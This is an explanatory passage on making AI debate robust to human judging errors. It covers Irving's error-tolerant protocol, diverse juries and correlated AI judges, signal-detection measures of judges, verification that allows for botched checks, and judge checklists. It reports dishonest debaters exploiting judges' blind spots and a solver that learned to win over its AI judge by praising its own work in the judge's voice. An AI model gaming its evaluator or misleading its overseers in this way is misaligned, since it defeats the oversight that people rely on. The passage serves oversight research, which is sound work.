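In a 2025 post, Irving proposes changing the rules of debate so that an argument has to survive a certain number of human errors. He starts from the standard theory, in which a large computation breaks a question into a tree of smaller ones and puts the questions at the ends of the branches to a person. The theory treats the person as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings the computation can't inspect. The person may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the oracle returns a probability for each answer.

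Running the whole computation would take far too many human answers, so debate follows only part of the tree. The theory assumes that the full computation would give a safe answer. If human errors are random, repeating questions enough times can achieve this. If the errors are systematic, the computation would have to find other questions that avoid the mistake, which Irving thinks is a lot to require.

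He therefore starts with a computation that is safe only if the human answers are correct, and adds protection in these steps:

1. Assume that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody needs to know which questions these are.
2. Have one debater, Alice, argue that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, try to show that it is false.
3. Let Bob choose a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. The rule may mark at most a share ε of the questions in μ.
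4. Whenever the debate consults a person on a marked question, let Bob replace the answer with any answer he likes.

When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that holds despite errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

For example, suppose a statement is true if at least 51 of 100 pieces of evidence support it, and human judges assess each piece. Only 49 support it, but the judges get two others wrong in Alice's favour, so the count comes to 51. With ε = 2%, Bob can reverse two of the 100 judgments, so he corrects both errors and the false statement fails. If all 100 pieces had supported the statement, Alice would still have won after two reversals. But an argument that needs all 100 steps to hold always loses, even if it is sound, because Bob needs to reverse only one. Prover-estimator debate also rejects such fragile arguments.

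Bob's rule would have to cover every possible question, so it would be far too large to write down. Irving instead uses a saved copy of Bob, as in cross-examination. The system saves this copy, called Cliff, before the debate starts and asks him whether to mark each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to the saved state after every answer, so his answers can't adapt to one another. The system also asks Cliff about questions sampled from μ to check that he doesn't mark too many. Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving had not worked out how to build up Cliff's rule gradually during a debate.

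The hardest part is choosing μ. It could describe the questions people ordinarily answer or the questions trained debaters ask them. Researchers can observe the debaters' questions, but these may be so strange that most of them fall within the small share of ordinary questions that people get wrong. If researchers estimate ε on ordinary questions and apply it to the debaters' questions, Bob may be allowed to correct only 2% of the answers when most of them are wrong.

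Measuring both on ordinary questions causes the opposite problem. A commenter on the post compared the human to an oracle that correctly reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The programs relevant to one dispute are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could mark them all, and Alice could then win only with a proof that didn't rely on the oracle.

The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when no true answers are available for comparison. The discussion under the post suggests two ways. Teams of experts could spend much longer on a sample of questions, and their answers could serve as a standard. Or developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly, which would base the limit on what still allows progress instead of on what is safe. The proposal is entirely theoretical, and Irving reports no trial with human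 judges.

### Juries with different blind spots

Another approach is to change the judge. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could limit the damage. Carro and colleagues, who describe this argument, add that it concerns the worst claim a debater could steer towards, not the average one.

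Whether voting helps depends on how errors are distributed across questions. Let w be the share of potential jurors who would answer a particular question wrongly. By the majority formula from the technology debates, replacing one juror with three reduces the error by

w − (3w<sup>2</sup> − 2w<sup>3</sup>) = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w).

This is negative on any question that most jurors would get wrong, and average accuracy doesn't reveal how many such questions there are:

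| How jurors err | One juror wrong | Three jurors wrong | 25 jurors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% are wrong on every question | 20% | 10.4% | 0.04% |
| 80% are wrong on a quarter of questions, nobody on the rest | 20% | 22.4% | 25% |

A diverse jury helps by lowering w on the questions that would mislead a uniform jury. Suppose again that each of three jurors is always wrong on 2% of questions, and that a debater arguing for the wrong answer can choose from 100 final questions.

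| Overlap between the jurors' blind spots | Questions on which the majority is wrong | Chance of a question to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| All three share the same 2% | 2% | 87% |
| All three share half, and the rest are unrelated | 1.03% | 64% |
| Unrelated, so they overlap only by chance | 0.12% | 11% |
| No two jurors share any | 0% | 0% |

The most and least diverse juries differ by only two percentage points in average accuracy, but the difference is far larger against a debater who searches for weaknesses. Even jurors with unrelated blind spots offer limited protection, because a debater with 1,000 questions to choose from would have a 69% chance of finding one that misleads at least two of them.

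Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far jurors make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses a standard formula for the variance of a panel's error. For K jurors with an individual error rate e, it is

e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

K jurors whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ reduce noise only as much as K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent jurors would. At ρ = 0.7, nine jurors reduce noise about as much as 1.4 independent ones, and adding more barely helps.

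Correlations among AI judges can be that high or higher. On one test in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), correlations within single-model juries were 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax family and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. A panel of judges chosen because they make different mistakes might do better, but choosing them would require knowing which questions each judge gets wrong.

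People may vary more, since pooling their verdicts on the story debates by Khan and colleagues removed most of their errors. But each person had read a different debate on the question, so the variation may have come partly from the debates.

The voting analysis by Carro and colleagues is the closest human test of the jury proposal. Groups in which most people shared a false belief still usually chose the wrong answer. The researchers did not recruit people for their different blind spots, and their debaters did not search for claims that would fool a jury. According to Carro and colleagues, the jury paper leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, how to make juries diverse, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to combine people with AI models.

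### Measuring what a judge can detect

Recruiting jurors with different blind spots, or choosing ε sensibly, requires measuring how people err. Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason to try. Their limits on debate apply when the protocol can only ask the human questions. In classical proof theory, protocols became much stronger once they could use information about how the answers were computed. No one can inspect how a person reaches a judgment in that way, but a statistical model might describe regularities in the person's judgments.

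Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a judge's ability to tell true from false from a general readiness to believe. If a judge accepts a share H of true claims and a share F of false ones, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

readiness to accept: ½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge can't tell true from false at all. With no leaning either way, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy and a d′ of 2 to 84%. Published percentages from two earlier experiments are enough to calculate both quantities for people listening to a lone adviser:

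| Adviser | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | d′ | Readiness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultants, New York story questions | 88% | 40% | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| Paid human persuaders, online quiz | 85% | 35% | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, online quiz | 89% | 46% | 1.3 | 0.56 |

In the quiz, people could tell true answers from false ones almost as well with Claude as with a human persuader. Claude mainly made them more likely to accept whatever it argued. Training judges to be more sceptical might offset that, but it wouldn't help where judges are poor at telling true answers from false ones (low d′).

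An average d′ can also hide kinds of claim on which judges accept false claims more often than true ones. On these, d′ is negative, and greater scepticism would make judges reject even more true claims. To find them, researchers could ask judges to rate every subclaim in a debate and state their confidence, which would give many measurements per debate instead of one verdict. A related measure, meta-d′, estimates how well a judge's confidence separates their correct ratings from their mistakes. If meta-d′ is far below d′, the judge has useful evidence but doesn't know when to trust it.

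A third AI model could then flag subclaims of the kinds people misjudge, and the system could withhold them or show them with a warning. This model would also make mistakes, and withholding a true subclaim might make the correct side lose the debate. This use of signal detection in debate is still a proposal and has not been tested on human judges. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* describes a related project to build realistic models of how people decide debates and use them to evaluate and train debaters.

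### Allowing for botched checks

Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions a single AI model, with no opposing debater. Their contribution is to quantify how often the person carries out a check wrongly and to include that error rate in the guarantee.

In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, and compares the relevant entries with the original records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a correctly executed check finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says. If the organiser executes checks correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes with probability at most

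r = 1 − c/J.

A running evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/r. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it immediately if a check fails or time runs out before then. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything said before.

More checks protect better against false claims, but each one is another chance for the person to reject a true claim by mistake. The table illustrates this with values calculated from the formulas, for a person who does 98% of checks correctly and wants δ = 5%, assuming that the model always answers adequately.

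| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 90% |
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 30% |

The method therefore needs checks that are easy to carry out and likely to expose a lie. It is poorly suited to a schedule with 20 requirements, since checking all 20 would take less work than making 60 random draws.

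Random selection stops the model from steering the person towards a convenient question, but it doesn't remove the person's blind spots. The value of c has to hold for every possible check, after any answer the model might give. A person who slips on 2% of attempts at each question has c = 98%, but one who always fails on the same 2% of questions has c = 0, which gives no guarantee. If the organiser always misreads one type of entry, a schedule whose only conflict involves that type passes every time.

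The researchers have not measured c in people. Their simulations used a second language model as the verifier, on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models, but not for others.

### Checklists and training for judges

The easiest remedy is to tell judges which mistakes to avoid. In written rules for assessing mathematics, Kenton and colleagues told their AI judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the solver might cite a theorem that doesn't exist. Under the second rule, the judge checks whether the solution contains a proof, which is simpler than deciding whether an obscure theorem is real and harder to get wrong.

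Telling the judge to ignore persuasion was less effective. The judge that saw no critique had this instruction in its rules, but the solver still learned to persuade that judge by praising its own work in the judge's voice. Human judges have not tried this checklist.

Some evidence comes from two studies outside debate, both cited by Zhang and colleagues. A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they rely on an AI system's advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. It reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. In a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing errors, so extra help for judges can backfire.

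Judges' experience with debates is weaker evidence about training, because no experiment has assigned some judges to training and others to none. The judges in New York learned over months to distrust GPT-4's habits, but they also learned to punish any falsehood severely, even an irrelevant slip by an honest debater. Debaters can learn to exploit a rule that every judge follows, so a fair test of a checklist would need debaters who had trained against judges using it.
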